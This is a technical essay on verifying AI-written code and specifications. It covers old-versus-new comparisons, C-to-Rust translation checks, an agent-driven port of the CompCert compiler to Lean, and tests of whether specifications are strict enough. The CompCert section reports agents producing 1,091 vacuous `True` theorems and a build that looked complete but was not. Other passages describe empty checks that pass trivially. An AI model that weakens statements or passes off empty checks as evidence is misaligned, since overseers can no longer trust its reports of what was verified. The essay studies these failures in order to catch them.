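The most useful step is probably to write the formal model from the requirements, not from the code. If an agent writes the model, it should be given the requirements but not the code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) asked language models to plan tests for faulty programs. The tests found 27 of 30 bugs when the language models were given a paragraph describing what the program should do, and only 2 when they weren't. The study concerns tests, but the same reasoning applies to a formal model.

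Different sources don't help if the requirements are ambiguous, as with the hotel discount. A **different person** can then help, especially someone who knows what the hotel intends. Instead of writing the whole model, this person can work out the bill for a few bookings by hand, including one of exactly seven nights and one of eight, to show which reading is right.

If AI systems write both sides, using two different language models is better than using two sessions with the same one. Some pairs are much better than others. In the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in their failures, while pairs of weak models tended to fail together.

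Defining the model differently from the code also makes it harder to repeat a mistake. The code may use a fast formula to find the smallest circle containing the three points. The model can instead try four circles, one through all three points and one with each pair as the ends of a diameter, discard any that leave out a point, and take the smallest of the rest. This is slower but follows the specification more closely, and an author who works this way is less likely to use the wrong formula.

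Trying to prove a simple property of the model can also expose a mistake that the code shares, as with Cedar's authorizer. The smallest circle containing three points never has a radius larger than the greatest distance between two of them, because a circle of that radius centred on one of the points contains all three. For the three points above, that distance is 2, so a model that returns 5.05 violates the property and the proof must fail, even if every other program makes the same mistake.

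### Old version, new version and model

An agent that changes an existing program can break parts it was not supposed to touch. Near the end of the compiler project, Claude often broke such parts when it added a feature, and Carlini had to introduce stricter automatic tests. Comparing the changed program with the old version can reveal such damage.

Suppose a hotel charges a city tax of 2 euros per person per night and wants an agent to exempt children under 12. Let O be the old program, N the new one and M the model, which somebody has updated for the new rule. Before the agent starts, the person who requested the change writes down how results should differ:

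for every x in P, N(x) = O(x) − 2 × children(x) × nights(x)

The formula also requires bookings without children to cost the same as before. For two adults and one child staying three nights, the price should fall by 6 euros.

The harness runs all three programs on the same bookings and checks the declared difference as well as whether N and M agree. The results point to different faults:

| N matches the declared change to O | N matches M | Likely explanation |
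|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The change works for this booking |
| No | No | The agent made a mistake |
| Yes | No | The old program already had a fault, or the model is wrong |
| No | Yes | The code and the model share a misreading, the new program corrects an old fault, or the declaration is incomplete |

The last row shows why the comparison includes the old program. An agent that updates both the code and the model might make both exempt every guest in a booking that includes a child. The code and the model would then agree, each reducing the example's price by 18 euros, but the declaration allows a reduction of only 6 euros.

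The third row is the reason for keeping the model. If the old program has always charged too little on New Year's Eve, comparing it with the new one would only confirm that the fault is still there. The tester should usually record the fault and have it fixed in a separate change, so that the declared difference stays simple.

Someone has to write the declaration beforehand, because a plausible explanation can make nearly any difference seem intentional, and agents are good at producing explanations. If testing shows that the declaration was wrong, a person should correct it and record why. The generator also needs to produce enough bookings that the change affects, as well as edge cases. For example, the request doesn't say whether the exemption continues when a child turns 12 during the stay.

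For a pure reorganisation of the code, the declared difference is zero, and the old program can judge every permitted input.

### Translating C into Rust

AI translation from C to Rust is a large-scale example of a change that should not alter a program's behavior. Developers want such translations because Rust prevents many memory errors that are common in C. The original program is available as a reference, so the translation ought to be among the easiest AI-written code to check.

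*C2RustXW* (2026) describes a typical system. A language model translates the program, and the system runs both versions and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the model tries to repair the translation. The system repeats this until it finds no more differences or reaches a limit on the number of attempts. The final check uses the same tests that guided the repairs, so a user should run a separate test generator afterwards, as Regehr did with Csmith.

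The checks built into LLM-based systems for translating C to Rust have often missed faults. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (November 2026) tested the output of eleven systems against the original programs. All eleven had released defective translations, and their own checks had accepted 86 of these. The study used sanitizers to check that the C programs were valid references, since undefined behaviour causes false alarms here too. For example, if a C program reads past the end of an array, a Rust version that stops with an error behaves differently but is an improvement.

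One of the eleven systems, VERT, uses a tool called Kani, which tries to prove that the two versions agree on all inputs up to a certain size. VERT had recorded 90 successful checks of this kind, but in all 90, Kani never reached the statement that compares the results. This can happen if, for instance, the limit on loop repetitions is so low that every run stops before the comparison. The statement then cannot fail, so Kani reports success even if the translation is wrong.

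Planted faults expose such an empty check, because it accepts wrong translations too. According to the same study, another system, Heimdall, tests its own check on translations known to be wrong.

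## CompCert4Lean: a verified compiler ported by AI agents and checked against the original

In the summer of 2026, AI agents translated CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy proved correct in Rocq, into Lean. Unlike the C-to-Rust systems, they translated the program's specification and proof as well as its code. *CompCert4Lean*, a November 2026 paper by four researchers at Tsinghua University, the University of Toronto and MIT, describes the project.

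From 11 August to 24 September, one of the four directed the agents, which ran in OpenAI's Codex. The agents started from 149,038 lines of Rocq code, and their Lean version has 391,963 lines. They completed all 4,908 proof obligations (the theorems and other facts on the project's list), using only the three axioms that Lean users normally accept. The first version of CompCert had less than a third as much Rocq code as the version they ported, and took about three person-years. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, 951 were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction.

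### What the proof leaves open

CompCert's theorem is Leroy's looser requirement that if a C program cannot go wrong, the assembly code CompCert produces from it does only what the program permits. The theorem depends on the compiler and on a semantics, or precise definition of what programs do, for both C and assembly.

In the port, the compiler and both semantics are new Lean code. The Lean proof relates them to each other, not to the Rocq originals, which Lean cannot read. If the agents had made matching mistakes in translating the semantics and the compiler, the proof would still have succeeded. A compiler that rejects every program would also satisfy the theorem, because it never produces wrong code.

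Mathematicians have the same problem with AI-written proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove this version would find the mistake. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. CompCert's translators made both kinds of mistake.

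### 1,091 theorems that stated nothing

The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most proofs for later. This let many of them work in parallel, because an agent can use a theorem from another file once it knows the exact statement. But a mistake in one definition could affect many proofs, so other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source before large-scale proof work began.

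The agents often had to judge whether two different definitions meant the same thing. For example, a program that never stops may produce an infinite sequence of events. Rocq has data types for infinite sequences, but the version of Lean used here does not, so the agents wrote a function that returns the event at each position. Floating-point numbers were also difficult, since Lean's own model treats all NaNs as one value. CompCert keeps their individual bits because a C program can store a NaN in memory and inspect it.

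The first audit found that 1,091 statements had turned into `True`. In Lean, `True` is a statement that always holds, so a theorem about a compiler step might have looked like this:

`theorem step_preserves_meaning : True := trivial`

The theorem has no content, although its name suggests an important result. The audit also found that the project's main file imported none of the translated files, so a successful build that seemed to cover the whole project had compiled only that file. A complete build would not have exposed the 1,091 statements either, because they are valid Lean.

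A checker has to compare how the old and new statements are built up from their parts, because logical equivalence is too weak a test. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which describes another translation from Rocq to Lean, explains that all true statements are logically equivalent. If a compiler is correct, for example, "this compiler is correct" is equivalent to `True`.

The expert tentatively suggested replacing each `True` with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for something unfinished. An agent pointed out that the statements would still be missing. The agents had to restore the exact statements and leave only the proofs open. One of the expert's three pieces of technical direction came in this exchange.

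The agents completed eleven broad rounds of review. Of the 166 units, the number with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one in the last round. Review and repair used 59% of the project's recorded tokens, about twice as many as all the proofs. The review was still incomplete, because 25 units had no accepted result in the final check of the list of proof obligations, and the expert waived two further planned checks.

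### How one became zero

The agents then worked through the proofs, and the expert stepped in to guide them when 471 obligations remained. At this stage they found two mistakes that the reviews had missed. Each made a statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

One bug was in the conversion of floating-point numbers from single to double precision. A computer stores such a number as a whole number times a power of two. Single precision stores the number one as 2²³ × 2⁻²³, while double precision has room for more digits and stores it as 2⁵² × 2⁻⁵². A conversion has to rescale the first form into the second, but the agents' code skipped this step and packed 2²³ into the double-precision format unchanged. The resulting bits represent about 4 × 10⁻³¹⁷, one of the smallest positive numbers the format can hold. Converting this to an integer gives 0 instead of 1.

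Four of the theorems about conversions were therefore false. An agent's failure to find a proof does not show whether the statement is false or merely difficult. Here the agents proved in Lean that each of the four statements was false, using the number one as a counterexample, which showed that the definition needed repair. The project's rules did not allow agents to change a statement just because they were stuck, since that would have made it easy to weaken the difficult ones.

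The other mistake was a theorem about number formats that was missing two assumptions. The Rocq source states these assumptions once for a whole group of theorems. The agents had done something similar in Lean, but Lean did not attach the assumptions to this theorem because its statement never referred to them. The counterexample was a tiny number format that the assumptions should have excluded.

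Early in the project, a prototype of the floating-point code matched CompCert on 54,789 test cases. That result gave no evidence about the code the agents wrote later, which contained the faulty conversion. A search for counterexamples would also have missed the 1,091 empty theorems, because they stated only `True`, which has no counterexamples.

### Three comparisons with the original

When the proofs were complete, the team compared the port with CompCert in three ways:

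| What the team compared | Tests | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Output and exit status of the compiled programs | 22,062 test records | 37, all explained |
| Intermediate program after each of nine stages | 18,807 programs at the higher optimisation level, 18,808 at the lower | None |
| Results of 202 functions from the specification | 37.4 million inputs | None |

The test records include random programs from Csmith and YARPGen, the test suites of GCC and LLVM, and programs that had exposed earlier CompCert bugs. To check the final output, the harness compiled each program with both compilers at two optimisation levels and ran the results. In 18,524 cases, all the results matched and the sanitizers reported no undefined behaviour. Most of the others ran too long, contained undefined behaviour or failed to compile with either compiler. In another 362, the port and CompCert agreed but differed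 from a third reference, usually GCC or Clang. Such a difference may point to a fault, but not one the agents introduced.

Of the 37 differences, 35 came from programs that pass a structure, a bundle of several values, to a function compiled by GCC. CompCert and GCC have different conventions for where the caller puts the structure, so the function reads arbitrary values from places the caller never wrote to. The differences disappeared when one compiler handled both the caller and the function. The other two programs have undefined behaviour. One uses a name that C reserves for compilers, and CompCert silently produces wrong output for it, while the port rejects it.

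Matching output is the weakest of the three results because, as with GraalVM, a badly translated optimisation can leave the output unchanged. For example, if the stage that removes repeated calculations missed some of them, the program would run more slowly but print the same answer. The port's own proof rules out most faults that would change the answer, if its two semantics are right. Comparing outputs is therefore most useful for the parts the proof does not cover, such as the parser and the assembler.

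**Intermediate programs.** To find stages that had been ported incorrectly, the team compared the intermediate programs that the two compilers produced, much as the GraalVM testers compared graphs. Partway through compilation, CompCert represents a program in RTL, a simple language in which each instruction does one small thing. The harness printed the complete RTL after each of nine stages and required the two compilers' output to match byte for byte. The team first extended CompCert's printing code to include details it had left out, such as the exact bits of floating-point constants.

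The comparison ended before register allocation because the port has its own allocator, which may legitimately choose different registers. Up to that point, the harness found no difference in any program that both compilers could process, with matches for 359,937 combinations of file and stage. According to the paper, this figure exaggerates the evidence because six of the nine stages do nothing at the lower optimisation level.

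**Specification functions.** The third comparison ran parts of the specification directly, such as integer arithmetic and the rules for converting between C's types, without compiling any programs. Rocq can turn these definitions into ordinary code, so the team could run the original definitions and the Lean ones on the same inputs. The team favoured unusual values, including NaNs, infinities and numbers exactly halfway between two possible roundings.

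Testing was especially important for floating-point arithmetic. CompCert takes its definitions of addition, multiplication and the other basic operations from a Rocq library, while the port uses Lean's own model. No theorem in the port connects the two, so the tests are the only evidence that they agree. If the inputs were spread evenly, each function received about 185,000. By the rule of three, a difference could still affect up to about 1.6 in 100,000 inputs of the kind the team generated. The team did not test single-precision square roots because Rocq's generated code does not include them.

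### Faults planted in the compiler

To check that the comparison of intermediate programs could detect faults, the team planted one in seven of the eight kinds of stage and ran 180 programs through each faulty version:

| Stage | Planted fault | Programs that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the first RTL program | Uses `>=` instead of `>` in a rule for branches | 55 |
| Turn a function's last call into a jump | None | – |
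| Copy functions into their callers | Misjudges which functions have only one call | 70 |
| Renumber instructions (runs twice) | Numbers them in reverse | 179 |
| Work out constants in advance | Leaves out a simplification of conditions | 27 |
| Remove repeated calculations | Forgets every value read from memory after any write | 39 |
| Remove useless instructions | Keeps useless writes to memory | 43 |
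| Remove unused functions and variables | Keeps all of them | 72 |

The comparison caught all seven faults, each at the stage where the team had planted it. The reversed numbering showed up in every program except one, which timed out.

None of these seven faults required any change to a proof, so the agents could have delivered a compiler with any one of them and its correctness theorem would still have been complete. The faults change how the compiler works, but the programs it produces still do what the C source allows.

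The team did not plant a fault in the stage that turns a function's last call into a jump. That stage changed 64% of the programs in the collection. The harness compares every instruction, so it would probably have detected a fault there too.

Most of the planted faults are also fairly crude, because they disable or weaken an entire kind of optimisation. A mistake that affects only one rare kind of C statement would be harder to catch. By the rule of three, 18,807 clean programs are still consistent with a difference in up to about one program in 6,300. That bound applies only to programs like those in the collection, which rarely include, for example, functions with a variable number of arguments or the jump tables that compilers use for long `switch` statements.

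### What the comparisons could not reach

The most serious limit is that the tests never ran the Lean semantics of C or assembly as a whole. If the Lean rules for C wrongly treated some ordinary programs as undefined, the theorem would not cover those programs. The compiler might still translate them correctly, in which case every proof would succeed and every comparison would match despite the error.

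CompCert itself once had such a gap. Campbell (2012), in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, gives this example:

`int zero(void) { return 0; }`

`int main(void) { int (*f)(void) = zero; return f(); }`

The variable `f` holds the address of the function `zero`, and the program calls `zero` through it. The compiler handled this correctly. But the semantics accepted calls to a function but not calls through a pointer to one, so it gave the program no meaning. The theorem therefore allowed the compiler to produce any code for this program.

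Campbell found the gap by writing an interpreter that follows the rules of the semantics step by step, proving in Coq that it matches them, and running C programs on it. This work also revealed a fault in the compiler, which stopped with an error on `x ? a : b` when `a` was an integer and `b` a floating-point number. Leroy later added a similar interpreter to CompCert. If somebody wrote one for the Lean semantics, a harness could run the same programs on both interpreters and compare the results.

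Such a comparison would still miss gaps that the agents had copied faithfully. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes one in CompCert 3.10. C allows several small values to share one machine word. If a program sets one of them before the rest of the word has a value, CompCert's semantics treats the newly set value as undefined. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no stage of CompCert that would produce wrong code as a result, but the theorem did not rule it out.

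The port also reuses CompCert's code for reading C source and for printing assembly, so a fault there would affect both compilers equally. Monniaux and Boulmé mention an earlier mistake in how CompCert applied C's rules about names. In a program with two arrays called `t`, CompCert used the size of the wrong one, so the program returned 3 instead of 4. From register allocation onward, the port's code differs from CompCert's in places, and the team could compare only the final output of these stages. But like CompCert, the port checks each allocation with a proved validator.

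The strongest evidence, the byte-for-byte comparison, covers only the stages between C and assembly. The guarantee from C to assembly depends on the semantics of those two languages, and it would hold even if the stages in between worked quite differently from CompCert's. The evidence for the semantics consists of the agents' reviews, the tests of the functions that the semantics uses, and the success of the proofs.

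The success of the proofs is some evidence that the formal statement is right. Xena considers a successful proof by far the best evidence for an AI-written statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A successful proof makes a false statement very unlikely, but it would not expose a rule that treats too many C programs as undefined, because such a rule weakens the theorem without making it false.

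### The advantage of having an original

All three comparisons needed CompCert, which has an unusually good record. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in safety systems for nuclear plants, and cites tests with random programs in which its rate of bugs was orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. Researchers can also print CompCert's intermediate programs and run parts of its specification. If the agents had written a C compiler of their own design, a tester could have compared its output with GCC's, but not its intermediate programs.

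A copy can be tested against an original that has bugs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions into Lean from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they tried to prove anything about it. By 9 November, a second agent had checked and accepted 4,071 functions. The work also led to 418 bug reports about CPython. Python has no precise written definition, so the copies, like Cryspen's library models, had to reproduce the bugs too.

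When the original is written in a proof assistant, agents can go further and prove that the copy matches it. Theorem Labs did this for 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook. A tool converted each Lean translation back into Rocq, where agents proved it equivalent to the original in the strict sense that excludes `True`. The agents handled 97% of the statements alone, and people spent about 15 hours on six difficult ones. The proofs are about 215,000 lines long, compared with 6,000 lines of original Rocq. CompCert's definitions are harder than a textbook's, but proving just the two semantics equivalent to their originals would remove the main doubt about the port. Agents have written millions of lines of proof for Signal's code, so the work seems manageable.

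Comparing a new program with the original is less useful once the two are supposed to differ. After the port was finished, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve it. The model added three optimisations and proved them correct, and 29 test programs then ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. The improved compiler's intermediate programs intentionally differ from CompCert's, so a tester has to rely on the theorem and on comparing outputs. For most programs that AI systems write from a request, a tester can't compare outputs either, because there is no earlier program whose output they should reproduce.

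## Testing a specification that may be incomplete

When there is no earlier program to compare with, the specification has to supply the right answers, and it may be wrong. Checking it against a program the tester trusts can expose some faults, such as rejecting a correct result. But agreement does not show that the specification is strict enough, because a specification that accepts every result would agree with every program. To test strictness, the tester has to give the specification wrong results and count how many it rejects.

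### Right results and wrong results

Let Spec(x, y) mean that the specification accepts y as a result for the input x, and let P again be the set of permitted inputs. A specification is sound if

for every x in P and every correct result y, Spec(x, y) is true

and complete if

for every x in P and every wrong result y, Spec(x, y) is false

A trusted program produces only correct results, so running it tests only soundness. For example, when a program sorts the input [2, 1, 2], the only correct result is [1, 2, 2]. If a tester tries every list of at most three numbers, each 1 or 2, as a possible result, 14 of the 15 lists (one empty, two with one number, four with two and eight with three) are wrong.

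| Specification | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in ascending order | 5 of 14 | [], [1], [2], [1, 1], [1, 2], [2, 2], [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2], [2, 2, 2] |
| It also has the same length as the input | 11 of 14 | [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2], [2, 2, 2] |
| It also has the same elements with the same counts | 14 of 14 | None |

All three specifications accept [1, 2, 2], so a trusted sorting program would not reveal any difference between them.

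The score depends on which inputs and wrong results the tester chooses. If the last condition required the same elements but not the same counts, the specification would accept [1, 1, 2] and reject 13 of the 14 wrong lists. With the input [2, 1], which has no repeated number, this weaker specification would reject every wrong list of up to two numbers and look complete. If the tester produced wrong results only by shuffling [2, 1, 2], "ascending order" alone would reject all of them.

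An unsound specification is just as easy to write. For example, "Each number is larger than the one before" rejects the correct result [1, 2, 2]. Testing the specification against a trusted program exposes this mistake as soon as an input contains a repeated number.

### Conditions that a computer cannot simply run

A short program can check each of the sorting conditions on a finished list, but specifications for provers often contain phrases such as "for every whole number x", which no program can check by trying every x. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed testing such specifications symbolically. The tester gives a verifier one input and result, and the verifier works out by logic whether the condition holds for them. The tester can do this before anyone has written the code.

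An example that Lahiri describes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) concerns a function that returns the elements two arrays a and b have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, which forbade duplicates in the result and also required this:

for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and in b

Expert reviewers had given the label "strong" to a specification for finding the elements common to two arrays, a and b. Testing it with wrong results showed that it was incomplete. For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts [2] and the empty list as well as the correct result, [2, 3]. The condition should have been "x is in the result if and only if x is in a and in b". The same evaluation found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

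Conditions that work in only one direction are a common source of incompleteness. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give an example in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, involving a filter in the mathematics library SymPy. The filter should accept a rearrangement of a list only if no element stays in its old place, and their specification requires every accepted rearrangement to have this property. They wanted the specification only to distinguish the faulty version of the filter from the repaired one, and it does, since the faulty version violates it and the repaired version satisfies it. They point out, however, that a filter that rejects everything also satisfies it.

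An easy first test is to check the specification against a program that does as little as possible, such as one that returns an empty list, refuses every request or leaves everything unchanged. If the specification accepts this program, it is missing a requirement. In the extreme case, any program satisfies the specification, as with the 1,091 statements that had turned into `True` in the port of CompCert.

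### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

A specification can be too weak even when the code has been proved to meet it. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of small Java methods, produced by six language models and two older tools. A verifier had confirmed that the code satisfied each one. Such a specification normally has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must then meet. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the language model had returned the Java code without any specification, and the verifier accepted it because there was nothing to violate.

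One of their examples is a method that turns lower-case letters into capitals, capitals into lower-case letters, and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote this specification for it:

- **Precondition:** the character comes between `A` and `z` in the computer's character table.
- **Postcondition:** if the character is a lower-case letter, the result is a capital letter.

The verifier reported no problem, although the postcondition is too weak and the precondition is too strong. The postcondition accepts `Q` as the result for `b` and any result for `B`. The precondition excludes characters such as `+`, which the method handles correctly.

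Spec-Harness gives a specification four separate scores, which show what needs to change:

| Part of the specification | Should accept | Should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Inputs on which the method works | Inputs on which it fails |
| Postcondition | Correct results | Altered results |

For each method, it takes five inputs and up to five altered versions of each result, such as a number that is off by one or two. It then uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts each pair of input and altered result and, separately, that the specification rejects the pair. If the verifier proves neither, the check does not count, so a failure to find a proof is not treated as evidence.

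Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Another 18.9% accepted every correct result but rejected fewer than a quarter of the altered ones, so they would have had a perfect score on a soundness test alone.

Verification can be misleading when a precondition is too strict. The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, an older tool, more often than those from any language model. But in 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the proof covered no real use of the method. A tester can detect this by checking whether the precondition accepts a few ordinary inputs.

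The scores can also help an AI system write a better specification. In a second experiment, Misu and colleagues gave coding agents the scores while they worked, and tested the finished specifications on inputs the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with a good postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code improved too, but the share of its specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45% on the harder benchmark. A stricter specification is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

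These scores are approximate. When two experienced programmers judged 100 of the specifications, the combined postcondition score matched their verdict on 67. Altered results may also differ from the mistakes people and AI systems make, a difficulty Lahiri stresses.

### Planting faults in the code instead

Another way to obtain wrong results is to plant faults in the code and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the specification rejects. Mutants produce results more like those of real bugs, but the score can be harder to interpret. An earlier benchmark, FormalBench, counts a mutant as caught whenever verification fails. For the method that changes letters, an exact specification scored 94%, because two of the 33 mutants behaved just like the original. An empty specification accepts every result but still scored 9%, because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check.

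In a sample that Misu and colleagues examined, only 27% of FormalBench's detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Most of the rest were time-outs or other verification failures. FormalBench's score still matched the programmers' ranking of completeness better than Spec-Harness did, so it seems useful for comparing specifications, but less so for finding what is wrong with one.

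Running the mutants avoids the problem of failed proofs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) does this with conditions placed in the middle of programs. For example, a program that merges overlapping time intervals should first sort them by their starting points. The condition "each interval starts no earlier than the one before" fails on a mutant that sorts them by their end points. The condition "the number of intervals is at least zero" is always true, so it detects no mutants. A condition can detect only faults that occur before it, so the score leaves out mutants whose fault comes later.

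The best untrained model in this study, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.63 for soundness and 0.26 for completeness. After training on conditions that had passed both kinds of test, it scored 0.81 and 0.68. The model is small by current standards, so the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves.

### When the specification is an executable model

An executable model gives only one result for each input, so its gaps take other forms.

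**Missing inputs.** The model may cover only part of what the program handles, as lean-zip's theorems left out the code that opens ZIP archives. The tester can find such gaps by counting the inputs the harness skips and by comparing the program's list of features with the model's.

**Unmodelled effects.** A model may leave out memory use, actions such as charging a card, and running time, which can reveal a secret. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a model of restaurant card payments that has no clock, so it treats a 180-second time-out as the same event as a cancellation by staff. The model can show what happens after a time-out, but not whether the time-out ever occurs.

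**Arbitrary choices treated as requirements.** The model returns only one result even when several are correct, as when a list sorted by surname contains two people called Smith. A tester who treats the model's choice as a requirement has an unsound specification. Checking the specification against a trusted program won't reveal the error if that program happens to make the same choice, so the tester needs at least two correct results for such an input.

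Conditions can contain the same mistake. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) asked for a specification of a search that returns "an index" (a position in the list) where a value occurs. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that required the index of the first occurrence. The code returned that index, so the proof succeeded.

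Their method catches this with two kinds of test. When Dafny checks a test of a method, it uses only the method's specification and ignores its code. For a search for 3 in the list [3, 2, 1, 3], counting positions from zero, the tests were:

- Dafny must be able to prove that the result is 0 or 3. If it can't, the specification may be too weak.
- Dafny must not be able to prove that the result is 0. If it can, the specification is too strong.

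Faria and colleagues tried this on 110 small programs. The specifications were equivalent to those of experts for 106 of them. In the other four, one postcondition was too strong and three preconditions were too weak. Tests of the second kind exposed these faults, and the model then corrected all four. In 7 of 165 failed attempts that the team analysed, Dafny had verified the code, and only tests of the first kind showed that a postcondition was weak or missing.

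### Checking a model against recorded behaviour

A tester can compare a specification of an existing system with recordings of that system. SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write specifications of real systems, does this. Each recording contains the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. Given the earlier state and the action, the specification has to produce the same later state.

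Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, applied this test to a spinlock, a part of an operating system that lets only one thread at a time use a resource. Four Claude models each wrote a specification, with these results:

| Model | Recordings matched | Matched among those in which the state changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 19 of 22 |
| Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 8 of 22 |
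| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 8 of 22 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 0 of 22 |

All four specifications also satisfied all the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. One invariant was that two threads never hold the lock at once. Haiku's specification satisfied it because nothing in the specification ever changed, so no thread could take the lock. It matched six recordings only because nothing changed in those either. A tester should therefore report results separately for recordings in which something changes.

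A specification that works in normal use can still fail to match a recording. Fable 5's specification failed all 11 recordings in which a thread released the lock. It did release the lock when run from the beginning, but its rule for doing so depended on an internal variable that the replay did not set.

Recordings are especially useful for catching specifications that describe the textbook method instead of the code. When SysMoBench asked a leading model to describe how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement, the model essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method instead of describing what etcd's code does. In the benchmark's earlier results, models wrote valid specifications nearly every time, but those specifications matched only about 46% of recorded behaviour.

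However, if the spinlock had a fault, a specification that reproduced the fault would get the better score.

### Comparison with a hidden reference

Some benchmarks test a specification against one that people have already written. *CLEVER* (2025) gives a language model a description in English, and the model must write a specification in Lean, then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, each of the 161 problems in CLEVER has two more tasks, which are to write the program and prove it correct.

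The program has to satisfy the reference specification, not the one the AI model wrote. Otherwise, the model could write a weak specification and prove a poor program correct against it. The proof that the two specifications are equivalent also rules out a model-written specification that is too weak, unless the reference has the same weakness.

*VERINA* (2025) first tries to prove that a specification is sound and complete relative to its reference. A failed proof may mean only that the proof is difficult, so *VERINA* turns to tests if the attempt is inconclusive. The tests include results the specification should accept and results it should reject. The benchmark's developers also run them on the reference itself, which matters because people make mistakes in references too, as Lahiri's evaluation showed.

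Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference to check a specification against. For a short and important rule, such as who may open a file, two people could each write a specification from the requirements without seeing the other's. If one specification accepts an input and result that the other rejects, at least one of them is wrong or the requirements are unclear.

### When code, specification and tests have one author

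High scores for soundness and completeness can be worthless if the expected results come from the code. Suppose a hotel gives 10% off the whole bill for stays of seven nights or more, but the program gives the discount only from the eighth night. Seven nights at 100 euros should cost 630 euros, but the program charges 700, so a test that takes its expected result from the program would treat 700 as correct.

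An AI system now reads the program and writes the specification "stays of more than seven nights get 10% off". To test the specification, somebody runs the program and records its output for seven nights, 700 euros, as the correct price. The specification passes both tests, because it accepts 700 and rejects altered prices such as 699 and 701. But it would also reject the right price, and a proof that the program satisfies the specification would still succeed.

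The four faulty specifications that Faria and colleagues found follow this pattern, since all of them were consistent with the code. For example, the English description of one method required a non-empty list, but the specification omitted this requirement because the code handled empty lists safely. Spec-Harness also gets its correct results by running a reference program, which is reasonable for benchmark programs that people have checked but not for new code that may be wrong.

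Le-Anh and colleagues tried to train models not to copy a program's faults into its specification. They inserted conditions describing the correct program into faulty versions of it, so that the models learned to write down what should happen. With the conditions from this training, two of the models became better at judging whether a program was correct. Their scores rose from 0.24 to 0.31 and from 0.28 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was modest, so a specification that a model derives from code still needs an independent check.

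The payment system at Dubray's restaurant shows how far a shared mistake can spread, because Claude models wrote the payment code, built the formal model and audited the system. The test recordings came from running the real code with an emulator, a program that stands in for the payment company. The formal model matched all 101 recordings. Deliberately removing either of two subtle rules from it made exactly the three recordings that depended on that rule fail, so the comparison could detect at least these two faults.

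The emulator, however, came from the same source as the code, so tests with it could not reveal a mistake that both shared. If the restaurant's system sends a payment request twice, the payment company refuses the second request and identifies the existing payment. The code looked for the identifier in a particular field, and the emulator put it there. A single request to the company's own test service showed that the identifier appears only in a link and in the text of the message. The code for recovering from duplicate requests could therefore never have run as intended.

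### Bringing in evidence from outside

People can judge examples more easily than formal specifications, so when a request is ambiguous, a system called TiCoder asks the user about examples. It finds them by having a language model write several programs and looking for inputs on which their outputs differ. Suppose the request is to find the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates and saves the answer as a test.

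Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the difference is large. The same method works for specifications. If one candidate specification accepts [1, 2] as a sorted version of [2, 1, 2] and another rejects it, the user can decide which is right without reading either. But if all the candidates are based on the same misreading, the system never asks about it, and language models often make the same mistakes.

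The person must also know what the organisation wants. Dubray rejected an early repair of the payment system that issued refunds automatically, because it would in effect have let every employee give refunds, while the restaurant already limited refunds to people with a separate login. The need for this limit was not in the code or the model, so no comparison between them could have revealed it.

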